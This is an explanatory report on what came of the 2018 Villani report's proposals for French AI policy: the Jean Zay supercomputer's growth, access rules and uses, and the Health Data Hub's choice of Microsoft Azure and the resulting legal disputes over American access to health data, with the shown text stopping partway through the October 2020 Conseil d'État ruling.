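# The Jean Zay supercomputer and the Health Data Hub: what came of the Villani report's calls for computing and health data

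## What the 2018 report asked for in computing and health data

The Villani report is a set of proposals for a French policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani handed it to the government on 28 March 2018 under the title *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (*For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*). It covers industry, research, employment, ecology, ethics and inclusion. Among other things, it proposed that the state build a supercomputer for AI researchers and a platform pooling the nation's health data. The first proposal led to Jean Zay, which the public company GENCI bought and the CNRS, France's national research organisation, runs. The second led to the Health Data Hub (the Hub), a public body created in 2019, whose use of Microsoft's cloud set off a dispute that lasted into 2026.

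Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the report, and the work ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani (2018) lists a team that included Marc Schoenauer, a research director at the national computer science institute Inria; four staff members of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy; and an engineer from the defence procurement directorate. The team recommended concentrating public effort on four sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security.

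President Emmanuel Macron responded the next day, 29 March, at the Collège de France in Paris. He promised €1.5 billion of public money for AI over his five-year term, including nearly €400 million for calls for projects and innovation challenges. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, de la Recherche et de l'Innovation, in *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), summed up his priorities as research, the opening of data, and ethical and social questions. *The Regulation of Public Data* reproduces, in translation, a passage of the speech in which Macron treated health as France's main data asset. He also announced a "health data hub", using the English name, to bring together the producers and users of data. Xinhua Silk Road reported that he also called for a framework of "national and European digital sovereignty" in the speech. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in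 France, reported that he promised researchers access to cloud capacity.

### A supercomputer and a cloud allowance

The computing proposal is based on the difference between training an AI model and using it, which is called inference. During training, an algorithm searches for the parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) with which the model best performs its task. The parameters then stay fixed during inference. Training takes far more computing than inference, which Villani described as light enough to run on a smartphone. That was a fair description of most models in 2018, but the large language models that followed also need a good deal of hardware for inference.

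Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A machine can split this work into many small calculations and do them at the same time. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has around ten independent computing units, while a graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands. A researcher with more GPUs therefore finishes each training run sooner and can try more ideas in a month. Villani argued for public spending on computing because the large private laboratories had an almost unlimited supply, public laboratories had nothing comparable, and the new interdisciplinary AI institutes that the report proposed would not attract good researchers without such resources.

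The Villani report called for a supercomputer for jobs that would occupy most of a large machine, and a cloud service for the rest. The large jobs needed thousands of GPUs, but they were rare and concerned only part of AI research. The great majority of applications needed only dozens of GPUs.

Villani wanted the supercomputer to be used only for AI. He insisted that AI has different requirements from traditional high-performance computing, which simulates physical systems such as the climate or the flow of air over a wing. The operator would have to renew the hardware continually, keep the software up to date with the latest algorithms, and store data securely enough that French companies would entrust theirs to it for research. Villani suggested that a body such as GENCI, which already had engineers and administrators with much of the necessary experience, could take on the technical management,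 provided it learned the specifics of AI.

Access would be free and limited to French research, starting with the new institutes, and to their industrial partners on joint projects. Villani argued that opening a machine to paying users makes it more rigid for everybody, and that only a free service for researchers alone would keep both the paperwork and the daily use simple.

The report took the details of access from a proposal by Allistene, an alliance of French research bodies in digital science, for a national AI facility called GENIAL. The proposal would have divided the machine into two partitions. On one, researchers could start work freely, and the managers would check afterwards what had been run. On the other, researchers would reserve time in advance. The open partition is important for AI because people developing a new method often cannot tell months in advance what computing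 it will need.

The proposal didn't specify the machine's power, price or delivery date. The closest it came to a specification was "thousands of GPUs", which left the government a lot of discretion. By November 2018 the research ministry was describing a machine that would extend classic high-performance computing to AI, rather than one for AI alone.

The cloud allowance was meant for quick experiments, often with unusual combinations of hardware and software, which supercomputers handle poorly and which researchers could already run on Amazon's or Microsoft's commercial clouds. Each research team would receive computing time and storage according to its needs, but not from Amazon or Microsoft. Villani wanted a cloud for AI developed at European level in partnership with a European specialist, so that the money would help both researchers and European industry. Elsewhere in the report, he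 considered a public-private partnership to help such a company emerge, and wrote that experts saw only one European firm, the French provider OVH, as able to compete internationally.

The cloud allowance was the more difficult half of the computing request. The state could order a supercomputer from an existing manufacturer, but the allowance depended on a European AI cloud that had not yet been built. The report did not say what researchers should use in the meantime.

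### A platform to replace the SNDS

France already had a national health data system, the SNDS, which joins health insurance reimbursement records to records of hospital stays and medical causes of death. Villani said it covered 99% of the French population and held 20 billion lines of reimbursed care, and called it unique in the world. It grows by about ten million hospital stays and 500,000 causes of death a year, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Création d'un hub des données de santé pour la recherche*.

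These are mainly administrative records. They show that the insurer paid for a blood test, but not its result. They are still very useful to researchers because they cover nearly everybody and show how patients fare in ordinary care, outside clinical trials. Villani's example was a study in *The Lancet Public Health* in February 2018, which drew on all French hospital stays between 2008 and 2013 and found that excessive drinking was associated with a tripled risk of dementia. The study was conventional epidemiology, so it is better evidence for the value of the data than of AI.

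For AI, Villani judged the SNDS unsuitable on three grounds:

- The law forbids users to re-identify patients, and this limits what they can do with the data. Training an AI system depends on good data and on the ability to follow a patient through successive episodes of care.
- Applicants had to pass a public-interest assessment before they saw any data, and had to describe their purpose and methods in it. AI research involves exploration that its designers cannot always describe in full beforehand.
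- The hardware, software and database served to manage reimbursements. Turning a list of payments into the history of a patient over several years takes a lot of reprocessing.

Engineers can solve the database problem with time and money. But the re-identification rule and the prior assessment exist to protect patients, and loosening them carries a risk to patients that better software does not remove. Villani recognised that access needed close control, but gave little detail about how this control would work once the assessment became lighter.

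As a remedy, Villani proposed a new platform for research and innovation that would eventually replace the core of the SNDS. It would start with the existing administrative data and later add genomic, clinical and hospital data, as well as data from the large national cohorts, groups of volunteers whom researchers follow for years. Hospitals would organise competitions around their own datasets and might charge for some services, such as training AI systems on their records. The state would decide who could use the platform based on the type of organisation, the purpose of the project, and whether it was research or a commercial service.

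INSERM, the national institute for medical research, already had the task of making SNDS data available to researchers. Villani said demand for the data "can only explode" and wanted INSERM to have the means to serve as the access desk. He also warned that the whole system would need much more staff and money.

He also suggested a single desk for requests to run experiments. An applicant would submit one file and receive a decision within three months. If the authorities had not replied by then, the request would count as approved. An independent mediator could step in when a company and a regulator disagreed about access to the "sandbox", a scheme for testing new products under temporarily lighter rules.

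The deadline was meant to address complaints about heavy regulation and slow decisions, which the team had heard in every priority sector. It is the part of the health proposal most open to objection. Under such a rule, an understaffed regulator approves requests by default, and the requests most likely to take more than three months are the complicated ones, which most need careful review. A wrong approval is hard to undo, because nobody can recall a copy of health records once it has left the system. More staff would reduce this risk, but the report did not make the deadline conditional on hiring them.

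### Dependence, data transfers and public purchasing

Villani raised concerns about sovereignty before any decision about where the Hub would keep its data. In the report's introduction, he described a habit of assuming that France and Europe had no choice but to follow Silicon Valley. His French examples were an agreement between Microsoft and the education ministry under the previous president, and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. He wrote that France and Europe could in many respects already pass for "digital colonies", a term he took from a 2013 parliamentary report by the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly.

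Villani opposed using trade agreements to guarantee the free flow of data across borders, which American technology companies had long lobbied for. He thought this would set back European sovereignty, competitiveness and consumer protection because data flows between Europe and the United States were so unequal. Much of the personal data sent to the United States was then transferred under the Privacy Shield, which had replaced an arrangement invalidated after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. Villani found that the Privacy Shield still had many grey areas and did not sufficiently protect Europeans' data. He wanted the EU to treat it as transitional and negotiate something legally stronger. His judgement looked sound when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in July 2020.

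Public purchasing was Villani's main tool for supporting European suppliers. He cited an estimate that the state, public bodies and local authorities spent €71.5 billion a year on purchases, and wanted some of that money to strengthen European AI companies. The law barred public buyers from favouring European bidders, with some exceptions. Villani proposed changing the rules at European level so that a buyer could take account of the state of European industry and prefer a European company where competition was plainly unbalanced. He acknowledged that France could not do this without its partners' agreement.

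One of the existing exceptions, for contracts touching the essential interests of the state, bears directly on the Hub. It exempts the buyer from the ordinary procedures, so the buyer may prefer a national or European supplier or negotiate with one company directly. Villani wrote that creating and controlling a warehouse of citizens' health data could easily be regarded as such a case. He added that officials were reluctant to use the exception because its limits were unclear, and he asked for those limits to be spelled out. The report therefore contained a possible but legally uncertain route to a European host for health data.

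Villani recommended that the shared platforms for each priority sector use open-source software and open hardware as far as possible, to avoid dependence on a single supplier. For cloud infrastructure in general, he wanted to rely on European companies. But he also argued that moving to the cloud does not mean accepting weaker security, since a specialist provider will be more competent than the overwhelming majority of organisations. This argument about technical skill applies as much to Microsoft as to OVH, and it does not address the possibility that a foreign government might order the provider to hand over data. Villani was aware of laws that reach across borders, and mentioned American arms-export rules when he discussed Europe's dependence on foreign processors. The US CLOUD Act, which allows American authorities to demand data that American providers hold abroad, became law on 23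 March 2018, after his mission had ended and five days before the report came out.

The proposal for the health platform named no host and set no condition on the host's nationality. The health chapter discussed national sovereignty only in relation to regulation. Villani argued that if French rules were too restrictive, countries with looser ones would shape how medicine uses AI. That argument calls for speed, whereas the introduction's idea of sovereignty calls for independence from American suppliers. The two aims conflict if the supplier that can deliver soonest is American, and the report did not say which should then take priority.

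## Jean Zay: from a planned upgrade to France's main AI research computer

Before Villani handed in his report, GENCI was already running a tender to re-equip IDRIS, the CNRS's computing centre on the Saclay plateau south of Paris, with a new supercomputer in 2019. The tender was part of a multi-year investment plan for France's three national computing centres. According to GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*, published in March 2026, the research ministry asked GENCI to act on the report's recommendation to give French AI researchers powerful computing, and GENCI added their needs to the tender. It named the machine after Jean Zay, the education minister who co-founded the CNRS.

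The timing limits how much of Jean Zay can be credited to the report. In an interview with Culot (2019), in *Supercomputers*, Stéphane Requena of GENCI said that deploying such a machine takes almost two years of preparation. About two years before October 2019 is late 2017, so the work probably began while Villani's team was still writing. IDRIS would therefore almost certainly have received a new machine without the report. The report could still have influenced the mix of processors and the choice of users, but GENCI does not state how many GPUs it wanted before the ministry's request, so its account does not show how much influence the report had.

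Officials gave the report more credit at the time. At a hearing in September 2019, Bertrand Pailhès, the national coordinator for AI, presented the purchase as part of the strategy drawn from the report (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). Renaud Vedel, who later held the same post, said in GENCI's *A new partition dedicated to AI for the Jean Zay supercomputer* (2021) that France had made equal access to supercomputers central "on the recommendation of the Villani report". Both men were responsible for carrying out the strategy, so they had reason to count Jean Zay among its results. Their claim is more convincing for the extensions than for the original machine, because Requena said in 2019 that the AI side would need more public money, and the government later provided it.

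### Why GENCI bought a converged machine

Villani had wanted a supercomputer for AI alone, but GENCI bought a converged machine, which serves both AI and scientific simulation. GENCI says talks with AI researchers showed that the two groups could use the same hardware. It also expected a shared machine to save money and energy and to bring the two communities together. The tender was probably just as important, because it had to provide for IDRIS's existing simulation users, and a separate AI machine would have needed its own budget and procurement.

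Most work on the machine's GPUs now uses AI. GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025 attributes only 2.5 of Jean Zay's 126 petaflops to the partition without GPUs (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Across all GENCI's machines, projects that use AI methods received 80% of the GPU-hours allocated in 2025 (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour).

GENCI regards this as proof that convergence was the right choice. It says that in 2025, for the first time, it allocated more hours to AI applied to other sciences than to AI research. That is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Its AI committee received 74 million of the roughly 100 million GPU-hours that went to AI projects, and the next largest share, about 3 million, went to the biology and health committee. The claim can be true only if GENCI counts much of the AI committee's work as AI applied to other sciences. This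 is possible, since that committee also covers "cross-cutting applications", but GENCI does not give the breakdown.

### From 14 to 126 petaflops

Jean Zay grew in stages, and the table shows the peak power of the whole machine after each one. The V100, A100 and H100 are successive generations of GPU from the American company Nvidia.

| Stage | Supplier | GPUs | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, first machine | HPE | V100s | 14 petaflops at launch |
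| March and November 2020, extensions | HPE | about 2,700 V100s in total | 28 petaflops |
| First half of 2022, extension | HPE | 416 A100s added | 36.85 petaflops |
| 2024, extension, inaugurated 13 May 2025 | Eviden | 1,456 H100s added | 125.9 petaflops |
| November 2025, Dalia (separate system) | Nvidia, through Eviden | 72 Blackwells | not counted in Jean Zay's total |

The first machine was modest by international standards. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, compared it with the American Summit, at 200 petaflops, and the Swiss Piz Daint, at 25. GENCI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an account of a visit by Vedel, gives a figure of 28 petaflops for the second stage.

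The 2024 extension cost €40 million. President Macron had announced it in June 2023, when generative AI had become a political priority, so ChatGPT probably influenced the decision more than the 2018 Villani report did. When the CNRS announced the choice of Eviden, a French subsidiary of Atos, GENCI's chief executive Philippe Lavocat said the sum equalled everything previously invested in the machine. The first three stages together therefore cost about €40 million. The state added €10 million for the engineers who help researchers use the machine.

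The extension increased Jean Zay's capacity for AI more than its peak power suggests. Supercomputer rankings count calculations on 64-bit numbers, which simulations need, but AI training uses shorter, less precise numbers that GPUs process much faster. The CNRS estimated that the H100s would multiply Jean Zay's capacity by 3.5 at 64-bit precision and by 13 at the lower precision used for AI. The new partition opened to general use in October 2024, according to GENCI's *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024).

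Dalia, which IDRIS also runs, has 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs in a single rack. They share 13 terabytes of memory, which suits very large models. At this size, Dalia is more a testbed for next-generation hardware than a new national resource. GENCI (2025) described it as a complement to Jean Zay, particularly for inference, and expected to double Dalia's capacity by 2026.

### How researchers get time

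Time on Jean Zay is free for researchers in universities, public bodies and companies, provided they publish their results. This is broader than Villani's proposal, which would have admitted companies only as partners in joint projects. There are two main routes:

- **Dynamic access** is open all year and takes a few days. A project can receive up to 50,000 GPU-hours for a year and can renew. PhD students and second-year master's students may apply.
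- **Regular access** is for larger projects and opens twice a year. Independent experts review each application, and a project can receive several million hours. Only research staff, including postdoctoral researchers, may apply.

Fifty thousand GPU-hours is equivalent to running about 5.7 GPUs nonstop for a year, or 64 GPUs for about a month. This is enough to adapt an existing model or test a new method, but far too little to train a large language model from scratch.

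The two routes meet much of the need behind GENIAL's open and reserved partitions. Dynamic access still requires an application, but it is short, and people with a new idea don't have to wait for a twice-yearly call. Most AI projects use it. GENCI's *Alice Recoque and AI Factory France* (2025) reports 592 AI projects with dynamic access and 81 with regular access between March and October 2025.

In 2024 GENCI added a third route, strategic access, for projects it considers important to national sovereignty. These projects receive hundreds of thousands of hours on the newest GPUs over two or three months. GENCI tested the idea on six projects that had applied for regular access.

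Villani's other computing request, a cloud allowance for each research team, has made much less progress. At the VivaTech trade fair in 2025, GENCI and the CNRS announced a partnership with Scaleway, the French cloud company that the Hub later chose as its host. The partners want to let users move work easily between Jean Zay and Scaleway's GPUs, and send it to Scaleway when the public machines are full. They also plan a joint laboratory on making AI computing more efficient. One of the first users, a start-up working on breast cancer, does its research on GENCI's machines and runs its commercial service on Scaleway's. In their announcement, the partners did not say who would pay for the overflow work or promise researchers any free cloud time.

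CLUSSTER, a publicly funded project that began in 2023, was an earlier attempt at such a link. It built a portal to give researchers and companies a single entry point to public and private machines. GENCI reports that the portal will not open in 2026 because none of the private partners wanted to market it.

### BLOOM and what came after it

The best-known product of Jean Zay is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an international collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained it there between March and July 2022. The collaboration's paper, *BLOOM: A 176B-Parameter Open-Access Multilingual Language Model* (2022), reports that the training used 384 A100s for about three and a half months, or 1.08 million GPU-hours, which is about 22 times the limit for dynamic access. The training occupied more than nine-tenths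 of the A100s that GENCI had just installed, so Jean Zay could support only one project of this size at a time.

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat estimate in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (2022) that training the model used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. They multiplied the GPU-hours by the 400 watts that each GPU draws at full load, so the figure excludes cooling and the rest of the machine. It is about 2% of Jean Zay's annual consumption, which the Cour des comptes puts at 19 gigawatt-hours. Some of the machine's waste heat warms buildings on the Saclay plateau.

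The auditors judged BLOOM a scientific success that led to no product. They considered its performance similar to GPT-3's and called the two models contemporaries, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 two years earlier. In their view, France failed to turn BLOOM into something comparable to ChatGPT because nobody took charge of the project afterwards and brought together the companies and money it needed. A supercomputer could not have solved this problem, because free computing time covers a model's training, but a company then has to pay for the staff to improve it and the hardware to serve it to customers.

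The start-up pyannoteAI shows that research done on Jean Zay can reach everyday use. Its software, which grew out of academic research, including at the CNRS, works out who is speaking at each moment of a recording. In 2025 the company trained a new model under the strategic access trial. The French state's digital directorate chose its technology to help transcribe meetings in Visio, the video-conferencing tool for civil servants. Hervé Bredin, a co-founder, told GENCI that the company could not have run the decisive experiments without Jean Zay. Bredin is a beneficiary speaking in his funder's annual report, but the use in Visio is a concrete result. Working out who is speaking is also a far narrower task than building a rival to ChatGPT.

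### Demand and use

The number of AI projects on Jean Zay rose from 72 in 2019 to more than 1,400 in 2024, according to the CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer* (2025). GENCI counted 1,693 in 2025, but that total includes projects on Adastra, its machine in Montpellier. Companies ran 12% of the projects and used 21% of the computing hours.

The Cour des comptes first assessed Jean Zay in April 2023. In a passage that GENCI quotes, it called the supercomputer a relevant measure that met a real need, and said its consultation of AI researchers confirmed this. Its November 2025 report again listed Jean Zay among the successes of the first phase of the national AI strategy. The court also praised the support engineers and found that demand had exceeded supply after every extension up to 2022.

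Demand for Jean Zay clearly exceeds supply, but estimates of the gap vary. GENCI wrote in March 2026 that demand had reached five times supply, and the CNRS gave nearly the same figure in its foreword to GENCI's *Annual Report*. In the same report, the director of IDRIS put demand for the new capacity at two to three times supply, and the chair of the evaluation committee wrote that the vast majority of requests had succeeded. The report also gives a total of 171 million GPU-hours requested across all GENCI's machines, while the allocations work out at about 125 million. If both totals use the same unit, which GENCI does not specify, requests exceeded allocations by less than 40%. The factor of five is therefore the highest of several estimates and is unlikely to hold for GENCI's machines as a whole.

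Researchers also used only 36 million of the 74 million GPU-hours allocated to the AI committee's projects in 2025. (GENCI converts all these hours into their equivalent on the older V100s.) The hardware may still have been busy. Allocations last a year, so a project that started in the autumn still had most of its hours left in December. Long queues would also leave hours unused. But some teams may have asked for more than they needed, in which case the hours requested overstate the shortage.

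### The distance from private laboratories

Villani justified the supercomputer partly by the almost unlimited computing of the large private laboratories. A rough calculation shows how far Jean Zay has closed the gap. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. Over a year of 31.5 million seconds, the 1,456 H100s would therefore yield:

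1,456 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 operations

If a leading company used 10^26 operations to train one model, Jean Zay's newest partition would need about five and a half years to perform as many. For a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations, it would need about 13 months. Both estimates assume that the partition does nothing else.

In practice no project gets the whole partition for a year. One of the largest jobs so far was training LUCIE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The French company Linagora and its partners trained it on 512 H100s over three months, according to GENCI. On the same assumptions, that yields at most 1.6 × 10^24 operations, about a sixtieth of 10^26. Private laboratories also need computing for the many experiments that precede a final training run, and they can give a single project a far larger share of their hardware than a shared public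 machine can.

Jean Zay has nevertheless greatly expanded what French researchers can attempt. Training BLOOM took about 4 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The H100 partition could repeat that training in about eight days. A public laboratory can now study and adapt large models and train medium-sized ones, but it cannot expect to match the leading companies' most advanced models.

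### American chips in a "sovereign" machine

Every GPU in Jean Zay and Dalia comes from Nvidia. The 2024 extension also relies on Intel processors, Nvidia networking and storage from DDN, another American company. Eviden built the racks and water cooling and assembled the system. Villani had already pointed out Europe's dependence on foreign processors. In his interview with Culot, Requena noted that the United States was imposing processor embargoes on China, and said Europe was not shielded from a similar embargo.

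Ministers and officials have still called the machine sovereign. Bruno Le Maire, then economy minister, argued in the CNRS announcement that the extension would give French researchers and start-ups the computing they needed "under sovereign conditions". Lavocat called it a "new sovereign infrastructure", and said at the inauguration that Europe, with its experts, could still make a difference in AI by joining forces.

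This argument is reasonable about control over the machine's use, but it does not cover the supply of chips. The French state owns Jean Zay, a French public body runs it on French soil, and French committees decide who gets time, so its users do not depend on an American cloud company's prices or terms of service. If the United States banned exports of GPUs to France, the installed ones would keep running, but the machine would be hard to repair or extend. Jean Zay has needed a major extension every two years or so to keep up with demand, so losing access to new chips would soon matter.

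The planned link between public and private computing shows how loosely officials use the word "sovereign". When GENCI announced Dalia in November 2025, it planned to build the link with DGX Cloud Lepton, an Nvidia product. Four months later, GENCI described the same service as a "sovereign" link with French cloud companies and no longer mentioned Lepton.

European alternatives are still some way off. Alice Recoque, a much larger supercomputer that GENCI and its European partners have ordered for 2027, will include processors from the French company SiPearl, but its GPUs will come from AMD, which is also American. SiPearl's first processor was so late that EUPEX, a European project based on it, had to scale back its hardware plans and drop its GPUs. The partitions that IDRIS installed in 2019 now need replacing, and the CNRS warned in GENCI's annual report that the budget for this is highly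 uncertain.

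## The Health Data Hub and the choice of Microsoft, 2018 to 2022

The government presented the Hub in October 2018, about six months after the Villani report. The Drees, the health ministry's statistics directorate, developed the technical platform. The INDS, an institute that already handled requests for health data, designed the support for researchers. A law of 24 July 2019 turned the INDS into the Hub, which officially came into being on 30 November, according to the Hub's data-protection impact assessment, *Analyse d'impact relative à la protection des données de la plateforme technologique* (2021). At the September 2019 hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, Bertrand Pailhès said the project had secured about €80 million.

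The Hub is a *groupement d'intérêt public*, a legal form that lets the state run a public body jointly with partners. Its members include patients' organisations, producers of health data, and public and private users. Its tasks under the law are to gather the SNDS data, make them available, and promote innovation in their use.

The government made this new body the access desk, rather than INSERM. It also kept the SNDS instead of replacing its core as Villani had proposed, and the national health insurance fund (CNAM) remained responsible for the existing data. The Hub was to receive a copy and gradually add clinical and other data. The Hub therefore depended on CNAM for its most important dataset, which later gave CNAM a say in the dispute over who should host the data.

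### How a project gets data

A research team that wants to use the Hub goes through six steps:

1. The team applies to the Hub, which acts as the single secretariat for requests. Studies that directly involve people, such as clinical trials, follow a separate route.
2. A scientific and ethical committee examines the project's purpose and methods, and whether it needs the data it asks for.
3. The CNIL decides whether to authorise the project. It has two months, which it can extend once.
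4. The Hub signs an agreement with each organisation that holds the data. The records arrive over a private network without patients' names. If the project combines several sources, someone must match the records that belong to the same patient. For the Covid-19 data, CNAM handled the national identity numbers needed for this, so the Hub did not receive them.
5. Hub staff place the authorised data in a secure space reserved for the project. The staff who prepare the data cannot move them between spaces, and those who move them cannot process them.
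6. The researchers analyse the data inside that space. They may take out results but not patients' records, and Hub staff audit what they export.

This procedure still requires the prior assessment that Villani thought unsuitable for exploratory AI research. The CNIL stage alone can take four months, longer than the three months he proposed for requests to run experiments.

The Hub does not ask patients for consent, because French law requires only that researchers inform them. It replaces the identifiers it receives with random codes. A patient's code differs from one pilot project to another, which makes it harder to link the datasets if they leak. Because of these codes, the Hub usually cannot find a particular person's records, so patients who want to see their data or object to their use must contact the hospital, insurer or other organisation that supplied them.

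### Why the ministry chose Azure

The Drees chose Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in February 2019, nine months before the Hub legally existed. It bought the hosting without a tender through UGAP, a central purchasing body that lets public bodies use its existing contracts instead of running their own competition. The Hub later took over the platform and signed its own contract with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary on 15 April 2020.

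The Health Data Hub's *Présentation de l'étude de réversibilité* (2019) compares eleven providers on security, on functions and performance, and on cost and time. The planners wanted a mature service that was officially certified to host health data, offered GPUs and data-science tools, and came with a contract they could use immediately. They found that only Microsoft's Azure met all these conditions. OVH had no GPUs in its certified environment, and Orange's business division had none in its sovereign service. Outscale, another French provider, had neither GPUs nor the certification. Santéos would have needed five to eight months and €2.5 million. Amazon and Google also failed because they lacked the certification, so the comparison did not simply favour American companies.

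The missing GPUs and certificates were real obstacles. The contract condition is harder to defend, because a tender would have produced a contract. The planners marked down five of the ten rejected providers for not already having one, which in effect rewarded Microsoft for being available through UGAP. The comparison also recorded only what providers were selling in February 2019, whereas a tender would have given them a reason to offer more.

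The Drees then studied what it would take to rebuild the same platform on OVH. According to the presentation of 7 November 2019, this would cost an estimated €2.2 million and take 12 months, against €0.9 million and six months on Azure. But OVH would then cost an average of €275,000 less to run every half-year, which would make up the difference after about two and a half years. Building on OVH would cost more mainly because it required more labour. OVH offered fewer ready-made services, so engineers would have to install and connect products from other companies. The Drees also expected OVH to be slower to add capacity and its security to be harder to manage.

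The €1.3 million saved on building was less than 2% of the Hub's funding, so cost was a weak reason to choose Azure. The six months and the ready-made services were stronger reasons. The planners presented Azure as a quick way to start and said they would move when French services had improved.

They also said the platform was as reversible as possible, and estimated that exporting 100 terabytes of data would cost about €7,000. That figure doesn't include replacing the Microsoft services that the platform used for many functions, including moving data, distributed computing and analysing security logs, which engineers would have to do on another cloud. The study estimated that work already done would save about 38% of the cost of a transfer.

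### Objections to the choice

French providers had no chance to bid, and members of parliament repeatedly criticised the lack of a tender. In March 2021, according to a question published by the Assemblée nationale, the anti-corruption association Anticor took the matter to the national financial prosecutor, alleging favouritism. The Hub replied, in essence, that its comparison had found no French provider that met its needs in early 2019. That supports the technical choice but does not explain why the ministry held no tender.

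Doctors' groups, including the Syndicat de la médecine générale and the Union française pour une médecine libre, joined a legal challenge over possible American access to patients' records. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the Hub and the ministry answered that the US CLOUD Act did not apply because the data were pseudonymised, meaning that codes replaced names. This answer is weak because pseudonymised records are still personal data under European law, since a detailed medical history can identify someone without a name. The CLOUD Act also depends on whether the provider controls the data, regardless of whether the data include names.

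The free-software association InterHop objected to centralisation as well as to Microsoft. It wanted local, decentralised hosting, according to a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale (2021). The Hub argued that scattered data were holding up research on Covid-19, and that each team on its platform could see only the data for its own project. A European host could meet the doctors' objection, but the data would still be centralised, which InterHop opposed.

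The objection from CNAM's governing council had the most practical effect. By March 2021, the council had refused to send the Hub a copy of the SNDS as long as the Hub used Azure (Assemblée nationale, 2021).

### What American law allows

Three American texts were at issue:

- The **CLOUD Act** of 2018 lets American authorities require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data are abroad. They need a judge's authorisation and must be pursuing a criminal investigation.
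- **Section 702 of FISA**, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets American intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the compelled help of providers. A special court checks that a surveillance programme serves foreign intelligence, but not that the agencies have targeted the right people.
- **Executive Order 12333** is a presidential order on intelligence gathering. It allows agencies to intercept data on their way to the United States, sometimes in bulk.

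Storing data in Europe does not remove the risk, because the first two laws apply to the company. Gwendal Le Grand, deputy secretary-general of the CNIL, explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Gwendal Le Grand* (2021) that the CLOUD Act can apply to an American company's processing in the EU, and that requests under section 702 can cover data stored outside the United States. The Hub's contract was with an Irish subsidiary of Microsoft Corporation.

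Encryption reduces the risk without removing it. It protects data that are stored or sent over a network, since anyone who copies them also needs the key to read them. But a computer ordinarily has to decrypt data before it can analyse them or train a model on them, and the readable data are then in the memory of a machine that the provider runs. The Hub's 2019 design also kept its encryption keys in Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service. A customer that uses the cloud only to store encrypted files can keep the sole key, but the Hub also wanted to do its computing there.

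The Hub added Customer Lockbox, a control that lets a customer refuse Microsoft engineers access to its data, and planned to refuse by default. This helps prevent unnecessary access during maintenance, but it leaves open what Microsoft would have to do if an American authority ordered it to produce data. The Hub itself rated the severity of unlawful access to its data as "maximal" and the likelihood as "limited".

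The EU's Court of Justice gave the dispute a new legal basis on 16 July 2020, when it struck down the Privacy Shield in Schrems II, a case involving the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The court found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against it in American courts. Companies could still use standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission, but they now had to check whether the receiving country's law undermined those clauses, and add protection if it did.

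Schrems II dealt with transfers to the United States and did not decide the Hub's central question, which was whether an American company's subsidiary could process health data inside the EU.

### The CNIL and the Conseil d'État

The CNIL had raised concerns before Schrems II. In an opinion of 20 April 2020, it noted that the Hub's contract provided for some data transfers outside the EU during the platform's normal operation. On 11 June it asked that only organisations exclusively under EU jurisdiction host the platform, according to an MP's question published by the Assemblée nationale.

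By then the Hub held real data. A ministerial order of 21 April 2020 had authorised it to collect records for Covid-19 research, including laboratory results, calls to emergency services and data from care homes. The Conseil national du logiciel libre (CNLL), which represents open-source software companies, and other groups challenged the order before the Conseil d'État. They used an urgent procedure in which a judge can act only against a serious and obviously illegal breach of a fundamental freedom, so a refusal to act does not establish that the hosting is lawful.

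The applicants challenged the order over both the choice of Microsoft and the handling of the data. On 19 June, the judge accepted that data stored in France and the Netherlands might leave the EU during the platform's normal operation. But she found no obvious illegality, and thought the applicants had not shown that American authorities were likely to request pseudonymised health data under the CLOUD Act. She gave the Hub five days to show the CNIL how it pseudonymised the data, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. She also required it to inform the public about possible transfers, and rejected most of the other requests.

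The legal scholar Julie Teyssedre points out that this ruling relied on the Privacy Shield (Teyssedre, in *Commentaire sous CE, ord. réf., 13 octobre 2020*). Schrems II invalidated the Privacy Shield less than a month after the ruling. The opponents went back to court, but on 21 September the Conseil d'État ruled that their request was not urgent, according to InterHop (2020). A week later the CNLL, InterHop, doctors' unions, patients' associations and others filed a new request.

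This time they asked the judge to suspend the collection and processing of Covid-19 data on the Hub. Failing that, they wanted the court to consult the CNIL on the effects of Schrems II. The CNIL submitted its observations on 8 October, which made the second request unnecessary. It could not rule out the risk of an American demand for the data. As an alternative to changing host, it suggested a licence agreement under which a company outside American jurisdiction could run Microsoft's software on its own machines.

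The Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 13 octobre 2020* (2020) distinguished two risks. The first was that Microsoft would transfer health data to the United States in carrying out its contract with the Hub. The judge found this unlikely. On 3 September Microsoft had agreed to get the Hub's approval before processing the data outside the region the Hub had chosen, and the Hub had promised the CNIL that it would refuse any transfer. On 9 October, the day after the hearing, the health minister had banned transfers of these data outside the EU.

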